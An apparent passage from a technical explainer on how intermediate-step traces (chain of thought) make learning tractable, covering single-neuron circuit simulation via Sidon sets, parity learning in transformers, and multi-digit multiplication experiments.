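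Paul Erdős and Pál Turán published a construction of Sidon sets in 1941. For a prime $p$, the set consists of the numbers $2px + (x^2 \bmod p) + 1$ for $x = 0, 1, \ldots, p-1$. With $p = 5$ this gives 1, 12, 25, 35 and 42. The sum of any two of these numbers determines the sum of their $x$ values and the sum of their squares modulo $p$, which together identify the pair. A set of $s$ such numbers fits below $4s^2$, so the number of steps is only quadratic in $s$.

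The padded input has length $O(ns+s^2)$. The padding depends only on the number of inputs and units, so all the information about the particular circuit is in the neuron's weights. The neuron has about as many weights as a circuit of this size can have connections, so the construction doesn't compress the circuit. The construction also works exactly for ReLU networks, and to any desired accuracy for sigmoid networks.

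### Why the number of steps is quadratic

Suppose every connection in a chain of $s$ units has a different weight. The gap between the steps of two neighbouring units determines which weight connects them, so all $s-1$ gaps must be different. They add up to at least $1 + 2 + \cdots + (s-1) = s(s-1)/2$, or 4,950 for 100 units.

This bound assumes that the neuron outputs every unit's value at some step and later multiplies it directly by the connection's weight. All the constructions so far work this way, but a less direct one might need fewer steps. Magen and colleagues note that *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) had already given a simulation of two-layer circuits that takes a number of steps proportional to $s$.

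### Learning with and without traces

Each step of a trace is a labelled example for the same neuron, with the sequence so far as the input and the next bit as the label. A thousand traces of 10,000 steps give ten million linear inequalities in the neuron's weights, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time.

The number of traces needed is proportional to the number of weights $d$, ignoring the accuracy and confidence parameters. The bound from Joshi and colleagues had an extra factor of $\log T$, which Zhiyuan Li removed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026). *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) describes Li's learner as far from practical, but linear programming is already efficient with the slightly larger number of traces that includes the $\log T$ factor.

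ReLU networks work in a similar way. If a trace shows that a unit's output was 3, its weighted sum must have been 3, and if the output was 0, the sum was at most 0. From the trace, a learner can tell which inputs activate each hidden unit, which is the hard part of fitting a network from its final outputs. The same information would also let a learner fit every unit of the original network separately, so traces make learning easy whether or not one neuron does all the computing.

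If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these neurons from final answers alone. As described earlier, the neurons can compute pseudorandom functions, which are hard to learn. The padding is the same for every secret key, so adding it to the examples doesn't make these functions easier to learn. Joshi and colleagues needed the stronger assumption that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, because their simulation was efficient only at constant depth.

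On the order of $d^2$ examples with only final answers are enough to determine the function, but finding it takes too long. This hardness result is consistent with the result for traces, because a trace of a pseudorandom function contains intermediate values that depend on the secret key.

### Copying an image classifier into one neuron

Magen and colleagues tested their construction on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained an ordinary network, the teacher, on 45,000 labelled images. The teacher had four convolutional layers with 4,096 ReLU units in total and correctly classified 72.15 per cent of the 10,000 test images.

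They then trained a single ReLU neuron, the student, on traces from 4,000 other images. Each trace contained the values of all the teacher's hidden units and its ten class scores. Training took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Over five runs with different random starting weights, the student averaged 72.11 per cent accuracy and chose the same class as the teacher for 99.48 per cent of the test images, so the two disagreed on about 50 images.

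The agreement shows that small errors in the fitted weights did not build up when the student used its own intermediate values. It doesn't show that a single neuron can learn to recognise images from labels. The student started with the teacher's architecture, including which connections exist and which share a weight, and only had to learn 243,658 numbers. Its ten output steps also left out the ReLU, and the program skipped the idle steps. Most importantly, ordinary gradient descent had already done the difficult part by training the teacher.

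### Parity with written steps

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies how traces affect gradient descent. The task is to compute the parity of $k$ unknown bits, written as +1 and −1. The trace combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which gives $k-1$ intermediate values. A fixed part of the one-layer transformer multiplies two values, so training only has to find which two positions to combine at each step.

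The gradient for a step contains the average of $x_m x_a x_b$ over the examples, where $x_m$ is the correct intermediate value and $x_a$ and $x_b$ are two earlier values. If $x_m = x_a x_b$, the average is exactly 1. For an unrelated pair, it is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size with $N$ examples, or 0.003 for 100,000. The correct pair is therefore easy to identify from the gradient, whereas the gradient for the final parity alone contains almost no information about which bits determine it. Kim and Suzuki proved that one gradient step is enough to learn any such parity from slightly more than $n^2$ examples of $n$ bits.

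They also trained four versions of the model on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with $k$ equal to 8, 16 or 32. For $k = 32$, the results over 350 passes through the data were:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | no progress |
| All steps, using the model's own earlier outputs | steps improved, final answer did not |
| All steps, using the correct earlier values | solved |
| All steps, with a filter on unreliable outputs | solved |

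In the second version, early mistakes spoiled the inputs to later steps. Teacher forcing avoids this by supplying the correct earlier values. The filter instead sets later outputs to zero until the model has learned the steps before them, so the model learns the levels one after another.

The order of the steps also affects how many examples a model needs. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* trained transformers on parities of 50 to 90 bits out of 100. The number of examples needed for 95 per cent accuracy hardly depended on the number of bits in the parity when every trace used the same order, but grew almost in proportion to it when each trace used a random order. More traces are therefore less useful if they come from sources that solve the same problem in different ways.

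### Multiplying four-digit numbers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After standard training on 80,800 problems with their answers, it got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the products. A model with 12 layers did no better.

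The researchers then trained the small model on the same problems with the steps of long multiplication written out. After every pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps. By the end, the model received only the two numbers and output their product directly. It solved all 1,000 test problems.

Both versions had the same architecture and ended with the same task, so the network could represent multiplication, but standard training didn't find suitable weights.

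When multiplying four-digit numbers, the standard model learned the leading digit of the product and the first three digits from the right, but never the four in between. A digit of the product can depend on several smaller products and a carry. In $12 \times 34$, the tens digit comes from $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds digit is then $1 \times 3 + 1 = 4$, and the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on four products and a carry. In the successful model, the first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at different positions, and the second layer collected the ones needed.

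To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues left out the written steps and added a second training target. At each digit of the answer, the model also had to predict the sum of the relevant products and the carry. With this target, the model reached 99 per cent accuracy. The extra target is specific to multiplication, though, and standard training doesn't always fail so badly. Bai and colleagues note that another group's model with two billion parameters reached 95 per cent.

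*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers as a single line of digits. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. But the grid already contains much of long multiplication, so the input format provides some of the information that a model would otherwise learn from example traces.

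Attention isn't necessary if the intermediate steps are detailed enough. Malach trained an attention-free network with 775 million parameters on fully written-out multiplications. It got 96.9 per cent of four-digit products right, compared with 5.3 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023.

Each written step must still be easy enough for the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on traces that broke each multiplication into simple products. The model computed these products correctly and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but it solved none of the multi-digit problems, where the last step required adding as many as nine numbers at once.

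Current models are still much worse at multiplication without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested solve over 90 per cent of three-digit products directly, but that even the best models cannot solve five-digit products. Small models fail on shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) limited answers to ten tokens, too few for long working. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40 per cent of two-digit products right and 2.6 per cent of three-digit ones.

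Overall performance has improved quickly. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test with products of up to nine digits, no model had solved the nine-digit problem as of May 2025. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all had perfect scores.

### Who supplies the steps

Training on traces shifts work from the learner to whoever produces the traces. For multiplication, a short program can generate as many as we like, because we already know the method. For an unknown function, often only the inputs and final answers are available. For example, an eavesdropper who wants to learn a decryption function has no traces of it, because producing them requires the key.

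A model can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own steps and receives a reward when they work. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn all the steps of a parity in one update if every correct step earns a reward. But checking each step still requires knowing the correct intermediate values.

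Rewarding only the final answer requires less information than supervising the intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that this reward can lead transformers to work in steps, but only with the right training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) first trains transformers on a mixture of parity examples, some with running parities and others with only the final answer, and then applies reinforcement learning. The model has therefore trained on some intermediate steps before it has to produce its own.

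The steps also take time whenever the model answers a question. A parallel machine can evaluate a five-layer circuit of 100 units in five rounds, but a neuron that simulates the circuit one token at a time has to produce 100 values in sequence, even if it skips the idle steps.

Bai and colleagues' model avoids this delay because it uses the written steps only during training. This works only if the finished network has enough layers to compute the answer directly. No transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compute a function outside TC0 on inputs of every length, so without the steps it would give wrong answers on some long inputs.
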